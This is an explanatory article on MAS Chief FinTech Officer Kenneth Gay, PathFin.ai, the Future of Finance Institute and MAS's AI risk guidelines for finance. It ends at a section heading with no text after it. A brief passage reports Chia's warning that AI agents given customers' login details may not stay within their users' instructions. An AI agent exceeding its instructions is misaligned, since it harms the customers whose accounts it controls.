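# Kenneth Gay on generative AI and its risks in finance

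## Kenneth Gay's role and the record of his remarks

Kenneth Gay is the Chief FinTech Officer of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He took up the post in February 2025, when banks and insurers in Singapore were starting to move generative AI (software that produces text, code and other content) from trials into daily work. Much of his public comment since then has been about how they should do this. He wants firms to learn from one another, match their safeguards to the harm each use could cause, and remain accountable when software acts for them.

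MAS has a wider remit than many central banks. It runs monetary policy and manages official foreign reserves, and it also licenses and supervises banks, insurers, capital markets firms and payment companies, which some countries leave to a separate agency. It is also responsible for growing the financial sector. The website menu above MAS's *Singapore FinTech Festival 2026 Concludes* (2026) has separate headings for Regulation and Development. Regulation covers licensing, enforcement and the rules against money laundering, while Development includes innovation grants and help for firms that want to set up in Singapore. The regulatory sandbox, in which MAS relaxes some requirements so that a firm can try out a new service in live conditions, appears under both.

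Gay's job likewise combines regulating technology with promoting its development. Singapore Government Directory's *Fintech and Innovation Group* lists his group under MAS's Markets and Development Group, with responsibility for both "regulatory policies and development strategies" for technology. So when he tells a conference that firms can adopt AI safely, he speaks for an institution that wants them to adopt it and will also judge how they did. That gives him reason to sound encouraging but also to be careful, since MAS would share the blame for a failure.

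Gay does not treat the two jobs as at odds. "We see regulation not as a constraint, but a strategic advantage," he told a panel in June 2025, according to *AI's ethical frontier in finance* (King, 2025). His argument, which concerns Singapore's standing among financial centres, is that rules help to produce trust and trust draws business there. King reports no figure or case that Gay offered in support.

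### From bank capital rules to fintech

Gay has worked at MAS for more than twenty years. According to his biography for Point Zero Forum, a yearly finance and technology conference in Zurich, he worked in reserves management and enforcement, then headed the teams for international financial relations and for financial stability surveillance, which is monitoring for threats to the financial system as a whole. He later ran the Prudential Policy Department, which sets how much of its own money a bank must have at stake to absorb losses (capital) and how much it must hold in assets it can quickly turn into cash (liquidity). The department's work included Singapore's version of Basel III, the international standard regulators agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis.

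His next department, Enterprise Knowledge, wrote MAS's internal policies on data governance (who may use which data, and for what) and built software for the authority's supervisors and central bankers. The biography lists generative AI within the organisation as part of this work. Gay had therefore written rules for banks and built tools for the people who enforce them before he took the fintech post.

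MAS announced Gay's appointment on 30 October 2024, in a release reprinted in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Setup Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN)* (2024). He became Chief FinTech Officer (Designate) on 6 November 2024 and took over fully on 1 February 2025. He kept his Enterprise Knowledge role until the day before. Bloomberg's *Singapore MAS Sets Up New Fintech Network Led by Former Chief* (2024) gives the same sequence. Gay succeeded Sopnendu Mohanty, who had led the FinTech and Innovation Group since its formation in 2015. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, said he looked to Gay for progress in payments, asset tokenisation (recording ownership of assets as digital tokens), AI and quantum applications.

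Mohanty left to run the Global Finance & Technology Network (GFTN), a body MAS was setting up to connect Singapore's fintech industry with the rest of the world. Its chairman is Ravi Menon, who headed MAS from 2011 to 2023. Mohanty stayed on as an adviser to the group Gay now leads. These ties matter because GFTN wrote several of the accounts of what Gay has said.

### Generative AI, hallucination and agents

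Most generative AI in finance relies on a large language model, which learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and writes an answer by repeating that prediction. Banks used AI long before generative AI. A fraud detection model, for example, gives each card payment a score, and a person or a rule then decides what to do with it. A generative model returns free text, which makes it useful for many more tasks but much harder to check. Lee (2025), in *Monetary Authority of Singapore MD On Fostering Responsible AI Adoption*, quotes Chia on everyday uses in Singapore's financial firms, among them searching for information, summarising it and writing first drafts. The Singapore bank DBS has an internal platform for such tasks, DBSGPT, which connects to several of its knowledge bases.

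A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. It happens because the model writes by predicting likely sentences, which are often true but not guaranteed to be. For example, if a bank employee asks such a platform what a customer must pay to end a mortgage early, the model may give a fee that appears in none of the bank's documents, in the same tone as a correct answer.

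A second kind of error looks the same to the employee. The platform may find an old fee schedule that nobody removed and repeat it accurately. The fault is then in the bank's filing rather than the model. Speakers on the June 2025 panel raised this problem, commonly called "garbage in, garbage out". Cleaning up the documents fixes this kind of error but not the first.

An AI agent plans and carries out steps towards a goal it has been given, with limited human direction and typically by operating other software. Chia said in November 2025 that financial firms already used agents to process credit applications and administer standard insurance claims, according to FutureCIO's *Guardrails, common standards needed to drive next wave of digital financial transformation*. If an AI assistant drafts a note on a loan applicant and gets the income wrong, a loan officer may still notice, whereas an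 agent may pass the wrong income straight to the next step, where it becomes the basis for an offer.

### MAS as a user of language models

The June 2025 panel at SuperAI, a large AI conference in Singapore, is the main source for Gay's remarks on MAS's own use of AI. Tom King attended the panel and reported on it for the finance magazine The Asset. Gay shared the stage with Annabel Lee of Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and Rajeev Hassamal, who led generative AI at DBS.

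According to King, Gay said that MAS had begun with machine learning for fraud detection and had since moved on to generative AI for internal purposes, under firm governance. It was using its own language models for tasks such as horizon scanning (the search for early signs of new risks or developments), compliance summaries and automated news gathering. King does not say whether MAS trained these models itself or, more plausibly given the cost of training, runs existing models on systems it controls.

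In all of these tasks, the software condenses more text than an official has time to read, and no customer sees the result. An invented item in a news digest does fairly little harm, because the official can look for the original article and find that it does not exist or has different content. Omissions are worse because a reader cannot tell from a summary what it leaves out, and in horizon scanning they are the more damaging error.

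King's report gives no figures for how often MAS's models make either mistake, how many officials use the tools, or how much time the tools save. Hassamal, by contrast, said DBS ran more than 1,500 models, had cut the time to build one from 18 months to two, and had 41,000 employees to train. The comparison is a little unfair, since a bank has commercial reasons to advertise such figures that a regulator lacks. Gay's account is good evidence that MAS had first-hand experience of generative AI by mid-2025, but it shows little about how well the tools worked and has little bearing on agents that move money or approve loans.

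### What survives of his remarks

MAS publishes its leaders' speeches. Its website carries the November 2026 Singapore FinTech Festival keynotes by its chairman, Gan (2026), *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, and its managing director, Chia (2026), *Advancing the Future of Finance*. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, also reprinted Chia's speech from the previous year's festival, *Creating the future of finance* (2025). There appears to be no similar published speech by Gay. He was scheduled to give a keynote at Google's Singapore office on 29 October 2025, but *FinTech Connect* (2025), the programme from the Singapore FinTech Association (SFA), does not include the text. Readers have to piece together his views from shorter and less direct material.

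Interviews are the most direct record of Gay. He spoke to a Singapore radio station about the 2025 festival, answering questions that someone else chose. The written description of the broadcast, MONEY FM 89.3's *Breakfast Special* (2025), refers to Singapore as a hub for "trusted, inclusive financial innovation". This is the station's wording, though a hurried reader could easily attribute it to Gay.

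Press statements also attribute quotations to him. On the festival's opening day in 2025, MAS and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced a partnership on AI in finance. In the statement that Indiplomacy (2025) printed, Gay described AI as "moving from experiments to enterprise use" and said MAS's priority was safe and scalable adoption. FF News carried a similar statement in March 2026, when MAS released a toolkit from Project MindForge, its consortium with the industry on AI risk. Institutions usually draft and clear such quotations in advance, so they are reliable evidence of MAS's position but not very informative about what Gay would say under questioning.

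King's report of the SuperAI panel falls between these. King was an outsider who heard the discussion, but quotes only one full sentence of Gay's and paraphrases the rest. It is impossible to tell whether Gay or King thought MAS's use of AI was "firmly governed".

Organisers' summaries need to be read with more care. The fullest account of Gay's panel in Zurich on 23 June 2026, on who is responsible for the acts of AI agents, is GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026). GFTN chose the headings, the order and nearly all the words. It quotes only one phrase of Gay's, in which he relays what firms have told MAS their clients are asking, so even the quotation is third-hand. MAS created GFTN under Gay's predecessor, so GFTN has little reason to dwell on an awkward answer. Central Banking's *With agentic AI, where does the regulatory buck stop?* also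 confirms that the panel took place, giving the same date and subject, and one of that publication's editors moderated it.

An earlier session, Part II of "Road to Agentic AI in Financial Services", dealt with policy, regulation and governance. The Point Zero Forum programme scheduled it for Wednesday 7 May, from 10:20 to 11:00, in Hall A. Point Zero Forum (2025) announced that the forum would run from 5 to 7 May 2025 at the Circle Convention Centre in Zurich. The page for the recording, GFTN's *Road to Agentic AI in Financial Services*, has no date or transcript, and its synopsis repeats the programme blurb word for word. The synopsis therefore predates the discussion and is no evidence of what Gay said in it.

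It is unclear whether Gay attended some events. MAS took part in UK FinTech Week in April 2026, and CFTE's *Building AI-Ready Financial Systems* (2026) lists a MAS presentation in London on 22 April without naming the presenter. Two days later the FCA and MAS held a joint showcase, which CFA UK's *Global AI Governance and Innovation Showcase* (2026) advertises with unnamed "senior regulators" from both. That event was under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so a quotation from Gay is unlikely to surface even if he was there. It is also unclear whether he spoke at the November 2026 festival. Singapore FinTech Festival's *Kenneth Gay*, an archived speaker page, lists five slots for him by hall, without titles or dates. Singapore FinTech Festival's *UK-Singapore AI in Finance*, the page for a roundtable he moderated with Jessica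 Rusu of the FCA, is also undated, though the roundtable's subject fits the 2025 partnership.

| Date | Occasion | Form | Source and what it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | Point Zero Forum, Zurich: AI governance | Roundtable | Programme from Point Zero Forum; shows only that he had a seat |
| 7 May 2025 | Point Zero Forum, Zurich: "Road to Agentic AI", Part II | Panel | Recording page from GFTN; the synopsis predates the session |
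| June 2025 | SuperAI, Singapore | Panel | Eyewitness report by King; one direct quotation, otherwise paraphrase |
| 29 October 2025 | FinTech Connect, Singapore | Keynote | Programme from SFA; no text |
| 12 November 2025 | Singapore FinTech Festival, opening day | Press statement | Indiplomacy; official wording |
| Around November 2025 | Singapore FinTech Festival | Radio interview | MONEY FM 89.3; his own words in the audio, the station's in the description |
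| Probably November 2025 | Singapore FinTech Festival: UK and Singapore | Roundtable, Gay as co-moderator | Page from Singapore FinTech Festival; topic and speakers only |
| March 2026 | Release of the MindForge toolkit | Press statement | FF News; official wording |
| 22 and 24 April 2026 | UK FinTech Week, London | MAS presentation; closed-door showcase | Event pages from CFTE and CFA UK; neither names Gay |
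| 23 June 2026 | Point Zero Forum, Zurich: governance of AI agents | Panel | Summary by GFTN; mostly the organiser's words |
| 18–20 November 2026 | Singapore FinTech Festival | Unclear | No confirmed appearance |

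## How firms are meant to learn from one another

Gay's remark that regulation is "a strategic advantage" and not a constraint also implies that rules can help a single firm make decisions. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let an AI assistant that drafts replies to customers also send them. If the bank does not know what its supervisor will expect, it can go ahead and risk having to rebuild the system later, but a cautious bank will wait. If it knows which tests and records the supervisor will ask for, it can build them in from the start and may launch sooner, even though the rules add work.

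King does not report that Gay said this explicitly, only that he described trust and safety as part of Singapore's financial make-up. His superior, Chia, came closer, telling the November 2025 festival that the strength of a firm's guardrails was one of the main factors in how fast it used AI and how much autonomy it allowed. He added that firms had asked MAS for more regulatory clarity. That gives Gay some support, though firms that ask for clarity may mostly want confirmation that their current practices are acceptable.

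The figures from the SuperAI panel do little to settle whether Gay's claim is right. DBS put the economic value of its models at nearly a billion dollars before MAS published any AI guidelines for consultation, so a large bank with its own specialists evidently did not need guidelines to start using AI. Adoption is also high under other regulators. Annabel Lee of Amazon Web Services said that 90% of financial institutions in Japan already used AI, according to a survey by the regulator there, and that 75% of banks in Hong Kong had at least one use for generative AI. Gay's claim is more plausible for smaller firms, which cannot easily work out what a supervisor will accept.

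### Three gaps and a shared library

In an interview tied to the Singapore FinTech Festival, Gay said MAS had found that firms could not see which AI solutions worked and lacked the skills to implement them, and that the knowledge they needed was scattered. MAS's answer is PathFin.ai, also called the Pathfinder programme, in which financial institutions share AI uses that have worked for them. When it launched in July 2025, Gothi (2025) described it in *MAS Pathfinder to help financial firms adopt AI responsibly* as being for firms in the early stages of adoption.

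The programme addresses the first gap by listing solutions that other firms have already used. For the second, more advanced firms explain how they put a system into service, which is often harder than choosing one. A single library, called the "knowledge hub", addresses the third. MAS's deputy chairman, Chee Hong Tat, opened it on 9 October 2025 with a first set of cases in sales and marketing, customer operations, risk management, and engineering and technology. Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Launches AI Knowledge Exchange Program* (2025) quotes him saying that firms "don't have to start from scratch".

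One solution Chia mentioned, an AI agent that processes insurance claims from start to finish, illustrates how a case is supposed to move through the programme. As Gay described the process, a firm first has to deploy the solution live and show measurable results. For a claims agent, these might be the time taken to settle a claim and the share of decisions that customers successfully dispute. The firm then shares what it did, and other firms judge whether it would fit their own setting. An insurer that handles mostly travel claims, with standard receipts and small sums, could reasonably copy much of it, but one that handles disability claims should copy much less, because the evidence is medical and a wrong refusal can ruin someone. Later users can then add feedback on what happened when they tried it.

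The programme grew quickly, from 20 financial institutions in July 2025 to over 80 by early October and over 100 by mid-November. Goh (2026) reports in *New institute to help financial sector adopt AI and implement new technologies* that it had more than 200 by June 2026. These figures count only the firms that joined. Data on how many firms put a solution from the library into service, or gave up on one, would be much better evidence of whether the programme works. The early participants also included HSBC, Goldman Sachs and Standard Chartered, which need little introduction to AI. They are useful members if they come to teach, but counting them overstates how many beginners the programme has reached.

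### What firms leave out

When an interviewer asked what happens if a listed solution fails or shows bias, Gay answered that each firm remains fully responsible for its own risk assessment and monitoring. This makes practical sense because the same software can work well for one firm's customers and badly for another's. A credit model that one bank tested on salaried employees may misjudge a second lender's taxi drivers, whose income varies from month to month, and only the second lender is in a position to notice.

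But the answer sits awkwardly with the second gap. PathFin.ai exists partly because many firms lack the skills to implement AI, and a firm that lacks those skills will often be poor at assessing it as well. Such a firm is likely to lean on the judgement of whoever used the solution first. The responsibility stays with it on paper while, in practice, much of the assessment has happened elsewhere. (Whether this also pushes firms towards the same few suppliers is a separate problem.)

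It therefore matters a lot whether firms hear about what went wrong. Gay said that they share "both successes and challenges", which may well be true in the programme's meetings. But the library takes in solutions that have worked, and both Chee and Chia described its contents as successful use cases. If ten insurers try a claims agent, eight abandon it and two do well enough to submit a case, a newcomer who consults the library will find two attempts, both successful. Those two insurers may be frank about their difficulties, but their projects survived, and the newcomer most needs to hear from the other eight.

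Firms have reasons to keep quiet about failures, such as embarrassment and the fear of lawsuits. PathFin.ai adds another, because MAS set it up and also supervises its members. A bank that tells its peers how its chatbot misled customers is also telling MAS. American aviation dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by having pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA instead of to the agency that regulates them and can take away their licences. It is not clear what protection, if any, a PathFin.ai member gets when it describes a failure.

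Competition also limits what firms will share. At the programme's launch, Chia called AI a "competitive differentiator" between firms and between financial centres, according to TechNode Global. If he is right, a bank with an unusually good method for pricing loans would be foolish to give it away. Firms would probably share things they all need that don't affect which bank customers choose. The other example Chia gave from the library, a tool that helps company treasurers manage cash in several currencies, is a less clear case because banks compete for those clients.

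### When a listing looks like approval

Software vendors can also get their products into the library. In June 2026 the Australian company Centelon (2026) announced that its automation platform Finnate had been "officially listed" on the PathFin.ai hub after an independent review. Centelon says vendors must pass several stages of vetting, with reviews of the technical design, analysis of cases in live use and direct checks with existing clients. Its chief executive called the listing "a signal of operational trust" for company boards.

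If the vetting is that thorough, a listing is informative, and a bank would be right to give it some weight. However, the release does not name the reviewers or the standard that Finnate had to meet. Centelon also suggests that firms in Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific islands cite the listing in their own internal checks. Those firms mostly answer to other regulators, and their compliance staff may know little about PathFin.ai beyond its connection to MAS. Gay's answer was meant to rule out this use of a listing. One press release cannot show how common the practice is, but it does show that at least one vendor sees the programme as a selling point with boards. It would help if every entry plainly stated who checked what and that MAS has not approved the product.

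### The framework Gay presented in London

Speaking at UK FinTech Week, Gay described PathFin.ai as part of a larger plan. *From AI Ambition to AI Adoption*, a summary by the Centre for Finance, Technology & Entrepreneurship (CFTE), names him as the speaker at CFTE's UK–Singapore Exchange. The summary is undated, but it discusses PathFin.ai, which did not exist before July 2025, so he was very probably the unnamed MAS presenter at CFTE's London event in April 2026. CFTE sells training in financial technology, and its summary leans towards concluding that firms need more guidance.

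The best-known phrase in CFTE's summary is that firms face a "navigation problem" rather than a technology problem. CFTE credits Gay with the point but does not quote him directly, so the wording is best treated as the organiser's. Gay made the same point in substance in his festival interview, where he said that firms do not know which solutions exist, which ones others have deployed, or how to assess and implement them safely. CFTE's shorter version of the summary credits him with the observation that many institutions duplicate each other's work, but the longer version includes it without his name.

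His framework had four parts, with international collaboration in support:

| Part | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Helping firms find, assess and implement uses of AI | PathFin.ai |
| Capability | Building expertise in dedicated centres | More than 30 firms with AI centres in Singapore |
| Governance | Practical frameworks for managing risk, led by the industry | Project MindForge |
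| Talent | Retraining staff as their jobs change | Map of how generative AI affects finance jobs |
| International collaboration | Working with other countries' regulators and firms | Partnership with the FCA |

The four parts are MAS policy, not Gay's own idea. Chia had listed the same four, in a different order, at the festival five months earlier, and most of the examples in the table come from his speech. Under capability, Chia also announced BuildFin.ai, which brings technology companies, research institutes and financial firms together to work on shared problems, starting with speech recognition. Existing language models struggle with Singlish, the local variety of English, and with customers who switch languages mid-call, so firms will pool data for a model that A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, is to develop with them. Speech recognition seems a better candidate for cooperation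 than most, because every bank with a call centre needs transcripts and having them won't win a bank many customers.

According to CFTE, Gay thinks AI will change jobs as well as tools, so firms have to invest in retraining. MAS works on this with the Institute of Banking and Finance, an industry training body. Goh reported that in June 2026 the institute and Singapore's trade union congress set a target of up to 100,000 finance professionals with AI skills within three years. Training is directly relevant to the weakness in Gay's answer about responsibility if it teaches people to test AI systems as well as use them. Counting the people who finish a course doesn't measure whether they learned to do both.

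The partnership with the FCA extends peer learning to regulators. The two authorities are to test AI solutions jointly, share what they learn as supervisors and hold events for firms from both countries. Singapore firms apply for those events through PathFin.ai, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. In the statement printed by Fintech News Singapore, Gay named testing environments and workforce readiness as areas where each side could learn from the other. The FCA already has a testing programme, and by April 2026 it had picked a second group of eight firms to try out AI under its supervision, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator selects firms for second cohort of AI testing programme*.

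Gay also said at the launch that the links would "enhance our AI solutions and improve adoption", as quoted in finews.asia's *Singapore and UK Form Artificial Intelligence Partnership* (2025). This was a forecast, and the FCA did not announce a number of joint tests or a date for results.

### Promoting AI and policing it

All of this makes MAS an active promoter of the technology whose use it supervises. In August 2026 it also committed S$220 million to innovation in the sector, including AI adoption, according to CNA's *MAS commits S$220 million to accelerate innovation in the fintech sector* (2026). This raises the question of whether MAS can be strict with a bank that adopts AI badly.

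There appears to be no published criticism of MAS on this point that concerns AI, and no reply from Gay. The nearest outside judgement is IMF's *Singapore* (2019), a technical note on fintech, which found that MAS had so far struck the right balance between innovation and safety. MAS welcomed the assessment, but the IMF made it years before banks had generative AI or agents to deploy. In a separate comparison of regulators, the IMF observed that countries differ in how much weight they give to promoting fintech, and that this can affect whether promoters and supervisors report to separate managers. MAS is not unusual in having both aims. The FCA, for example, presented its partnership with Singapore as part of its own commitment to economic growth.

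MAS holds that the two aims support each other, since firms adopt AI faster when they have good controls. This is often true, and officials who have watched many firms deploy a system will probably supervise it better than officials who have only read about it. But the aims can conflict when safety requires firms to slow down. Suppose MAS found a serious fault in a tool that dozens of firms had taken from the PathFin.ai library. If it ordered them to stop using the tool, it would be admitting that its own programme had helped spread the fault. An official might still act at once, but would have a reason to hope that the problem was smaller than it looked.

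In June 2026 MAS announced that it would partly separate its promotion of AI from its role as regulator. A new body, the Future of Finance Institute, would build on PathFin.ai and work directly with firms to speed up adoption, while MAS would continue to set policy and rules. The institute opened on 3 November 2026. Its interim chief executive, Alan Lim, remains head of MAS's financial infrastructure and AI office, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS' Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*. Two weeks after the opening, MAS and the institute jointly announced a set of AI initiatives (MAS, 2026).

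The institute's board is to include MAS, major financial institutions, technology firms and academics, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS establishes Future of Finance Institute to scale financial innovation* (2026). The institute will also update the industry's AI risk management toolkit and add guides for deploying agents. So a body whose stated purpose is faster adoption, with technology firms on its board, will help write the advice on safe adoption. That advice may still be good, because the people who build and run these systems know where they fail. A permanent chief executive with no job at MAS would make the institute's separation from MAS more convincing, as would a rule on what the institute may tell supervisors when a member firm reports a failure.

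## Errors, data and suppliers: controls in proportion to risk

A bank that copies a chatbot from the PathFin.ai library still has to decide how thoroughly to test it, who checks its answers and what to do if the supplier fails. In its guidelines on AI risk management, finalised on 7 October 2026, MAS asks every financial institution to match its controls to the harm that each use of AI could cause.

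Gay takes the same position in general terms, but the accounts of his remarks do not appear to quote him on hallucination, leaked data or dependence on shared suppliers. The closest remark is "garbage in, garbage out", which King attributed to the SuperAI panel as a whole. The guidelines and the handbooks the industry wrote alongside them are better evidence of MAS's view on these risks.

### From a list of risks to guidelines

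MAS started with broad principles. In 2018 it issued 14 of them, on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, as the law firm Linklaters recalls in Linklaters' *MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. Project MindForge, which MAS launched in mid-2023, turned to generative AI. Its first framework came out that November, more than a year before Gay took office, and sorted the risks into seven dimensions:

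- accountability and governance
- monitoring and stability
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and bias
- legal and regulatory
- ethics and impact
- cyber and data security

A list like this helps a bank notice risks it had overlooked. But it gives no guidance on how much to do about each one, and it has no separate dimension for dependence on shared suppliers.

The draft guidelines of November 2025 went further. *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes four parts. The board and senior management oversee AI risk. Each financial firm identifies where it uses AI, keeps an inventory of those uses and assesses how much each one matters. It applies controls across the life of each system, from choosing the data to switching the system off, and makes sure it has the staff and computing infrastructure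 to do all this. MAS's announcement, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), quoted Ho Hern Shin, who oversees financial supervision at MAS, rather than Gay.

On 20 March 2026 MAS and a MindForge consortium of 24 firms published a toolkit with a set of case studies and a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice. The handbook follows the same four parts as the draft guidelines. In the release announcing the toolkit, reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), Gay did not mention any particular risk. He called the toolkit "a major step forward" towards responsible adoption and said BuildFin.ai would be the foundation for the next phase of work on AI risk.

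The final guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. MAS said respondents to the consultation had strongly supported a proportionate, principles-based approach (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The clearest change is to the timetable, which MAS had proposed as a single 12-month transition period. Firms now have until October 2027 for oversight, the inventory and the assessments, and until October 2028 for the life-cycle controls and capabilities (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents.

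The split makes sense because a firm can't match controls to risk before it knows what systems it is running. But testing, data management and the handling of outside suppliers fall in the later group. A bank could therefore identify a high-risk chatbot in 2027 and have another year before MAS expects the full set of controls on it. MAS's older rules on technology risk and outsourcing apply in the meantime. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence in itself, though MAS considers a firm's compliance when judging how risky the firm is.

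### Hallucination

If a bank's chatbot gives a customer a made-up loan term and she acts on it, she may miss a payment or turn down a better offer, and the bank may have to compensate her. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave them wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

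No known control eliminates hallucination, so firms combine several. A bank can make the model answer only from approved documents and show the passage it relied on. A second program can compare the answer with that passage and block the answer if the two disagree. Staff can review answers before or after customers see them. The draft guidelines cover these measures under evaluation and testing, human oversight, and monitoring after launch. MAS also wanted firms to add guardrails where testing exposed a weakness. Four days after the MindForge toolkit appeared, the Association of Banks in Singapore published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann Asia describe the handbook, which includes a case study on summarising documents.

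The more often people will use a system, the more testing it needs. Suppose a bank asks a chatbot 300 questions and finds no errors. A chatbot that gets 1% of its answers wrong would still pass that test about one time in twenty. If customers ask it 20,000 questions a month, it would give about 200 wrong answers. The same test would be more than enough for a tool that writes 50 summaries a month for people who know the subject.

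Language models also pose a problem for auditors, because the same question can produce different answers on different days. In its draft, MAS asked firms to document development so that others could reproduce and audit it. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, replied that reproducing results was unrealistic and that MAS should look at whether a firm's methods could be audited. That seems right for individual answers, but a bank should still be able to reproduce an error rate. If the rate changes a lot between two runs of the same test, the test is too small or the system isn't ready.

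### One model, two uses

Suppose a bank licenses a language model from a supplier and uses it to draft summaries of long documents for staff and to answer customers' questions about their loans.

In the draft, MAS asked firms to assess each use on at least three criteria. Impact is the harm that would follow if the AI went wrong. Complexity is how intricate or novel the technology is, and so how hard it is to understand. Reliance is how far the firm depends on the output without a person checking it. The firm assesses the risk before any controls and again with them in place, to see what risk remains.

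The two jobs score the same on complexity, since they use the same model. They differ on the other two criteria. A bad summary misleads an employee who has the original document, while a bad answer reaches a borrower who has no reason to doubt it and may act on it within minutes. The guidelines leave the choice of controls to the firm, but a sensible bank might end up with something like this:

| | Summaries for staff | Answers to loan customers |
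|---|---|---|
| Impact | Usually low | High |
| Complexity | High | High |
| Reliance | Low while staff check the original | High, since customers see answers directly |
| Testing before launch | Compare a sample with the originals | Large set of questions with known answers, reviewed by a separate team |
| Fairness | Light check | Compare accuracy across languages and customer groups |
| Transparency | Label drafts as AI-written | Tell customers they are dealing with AI and how to dispute an answer |
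| Human oversight | The reader corrects the draft | Staff take over complaints and cases of hardship |
| After launch | Occasional spot checks | Continuous monitoring, with a new test after each change of model |
| If the model fails | Staff read the documents | A staffed phone line stands ready |

Both uses would go into the inventory if the summaries are part of the bank's normal work. An analyst who occasionally uses the tool to summarise research papers would probably need only the bank's basic AI policy, because MAS treated such use in the draft as outside business processes.

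The low score for summaries can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. If the summaries are good for six months, staff will stop opening the originals, and reliance goes up. If a loan officer starts using them to decide applications, impact goes up too, because a summary that omits a borrower's second job could lead the bank to refuse that person a mortgage. A bank that graded the tool only once, as "internal", would miss both changes.

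ASIFMA's letter is not quite consistent about internal tools. ASIFMA argues that whether a tool is internal should inform the assessment but not settle it, which is the better position. But it also asks MAS to treat internal applications such as contract review tools as lower-risk, with minimal obligations.

Most ASIFMA members also wanted MAS to drop complexity as a main criterion. They pointed out that a simple model can seriously harm customers while an intricate internal one does very little harm, and they objected to MAS treating all AI agents as complex. The example gives them some support, because complexity didn't distinguish the two jobs. But it does distinguish two tools that do the same job. A bank that answered loan questions with a menu of fixed replies written by its lawyers could check every reply before launch, which it can't do with a language model. Complexity is therefore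 a good guide to how hard an error will be to find, but not to how bad it would be. It makes sense to require more testing for complex tools, but not to classify a use as high-risk because of complexity alone.

### Data

Matching controls to risk is harder with data, because the tool whose errors matter less can handle the more sensitive information. The loan chatbot may need little more than the product terms published on the bank's website, while the summarising tool may take in customers' files, merger plans or a report on a suspected money launderer. If a bank gave each use a single risk grade and relaxed every control on the summaries because their grade was low, its most sensitive material would have the weakest protection.

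Data can leak in several ways. An employee may paste a client's accounts into a public chatbot whose owner keeps the text. A supplier may store the bank's data for longer than the bank realises. Even with no attacker and no fault in the model, a search assistant with access to every folder in the bank may show a junior employee the salary file because nobody had set limits on who could read what.

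If a bank tunes a model on the records of past borrowers, few of whom were self-employed, the model will probably do worse for self-employed people. In the draft, MAS expected firms to use representative, high-quality data that is fit for purpose, to have clear governance over that data, and to have separate controls for cybersecurity.

A bank usually can't see any of the training data behind a model from an outside supplier. In its draft, MAS proposed "compensatory testing", in which a firm runs its own tests to make up for what the supplier won't disclose. A bank could, for example, send the loan chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name and compare the replies. ASIFMA asked how a firm should decide that a supplier's disclosure is inadequate, and whether firms need people's explicit consent before their data trains a third party's model. Both questions are fair,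 but the first matters less in practice, because a bank that would have to compensate the customer has reason to run such tests however much the supplier discloses.

Customers can also create risks by giving AI agents the login details of their financial accounts. On 19 November 2026 Chia warned the public not to do this because there are still insufficient safeguards to keep such tools safe and within their users' instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026). A bank's own controls are of limited help here, since an agent with the right password looks much like the customer.

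### What the industry wanted changed

In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work. One large difference is who decides what counts as high-risk. The EU's law names certain uses, including most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. MAS leaves the decision to each financial institution, which suits unusual cases better but gives the institution an incentive to understate its own risks.

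ASIFMA supported the overall approach but argued that a full record for every use of AI would be an "immense operational burden" and could put firms off adopting new tools. It proposed recording only a few details for minor uses. This is reasonable as long as minor uses are still recorded, because a firm can't notice that a tool has become important if it never recorded the tool. ASIFMA also opposed requiring firms with material AI risk to set up a new committee, arguing that most already have risk committees able to do the work. A small insurer in particular would gain very little from a second committee with the same members.

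ASIFMA's requests on testing were weaker. It proposed that firms could deploy small pilots before they had finished evaluating and testing them. That would do little harm with a tool that sorts internal emails, but the proposal as worded did not exclude cases like the loan chatbot, which would be tested on real borrowers. ASIFMA also said some designs may not allow "kill switches", which shut a system off at once, and asked when slower or partial measures would be enough. The bank can switch off a loan chatbot and send customers to the phone line, but it would struggle to switch off a fraud model that every card payment has to pass through. For that model, a simpler set of backup rules would be more useful.

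ASIFMA also complained that the draft dwelt on risks and barely mentioned benefits, which might lead firms to think that MAS discouraged AI. Few firms in Singapore probably thought so, because MAS puts so much effort into promoting AI.

MAS met some of these requests. ASIFMA had asked for toolkits and suggested phasing. The MindForge handbook came seven weeks after the letter, and the two-stage timetable came in October. MAS seems to have refused ASIFMA's request on suppliers, though. ASIFMA wanted the guidelines to cover mainly AI that a firm buys directly, and not AI that a supplier uses to provide another service, which the firm may be unable to see or control. Under the final guidelines, firms are accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when third parties develop, operate or provide it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under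 new MAS guidelines* (2026). This is clearly right for the customer, who chose the bank and has never heard of its suppliers. But the bank must answer for things it can't inspect, and its main remedy is to write better contracts or find another supplier. A small firm has little hope of negotiating terms with one of the largest AI companies.

### Ten banks and one supplier

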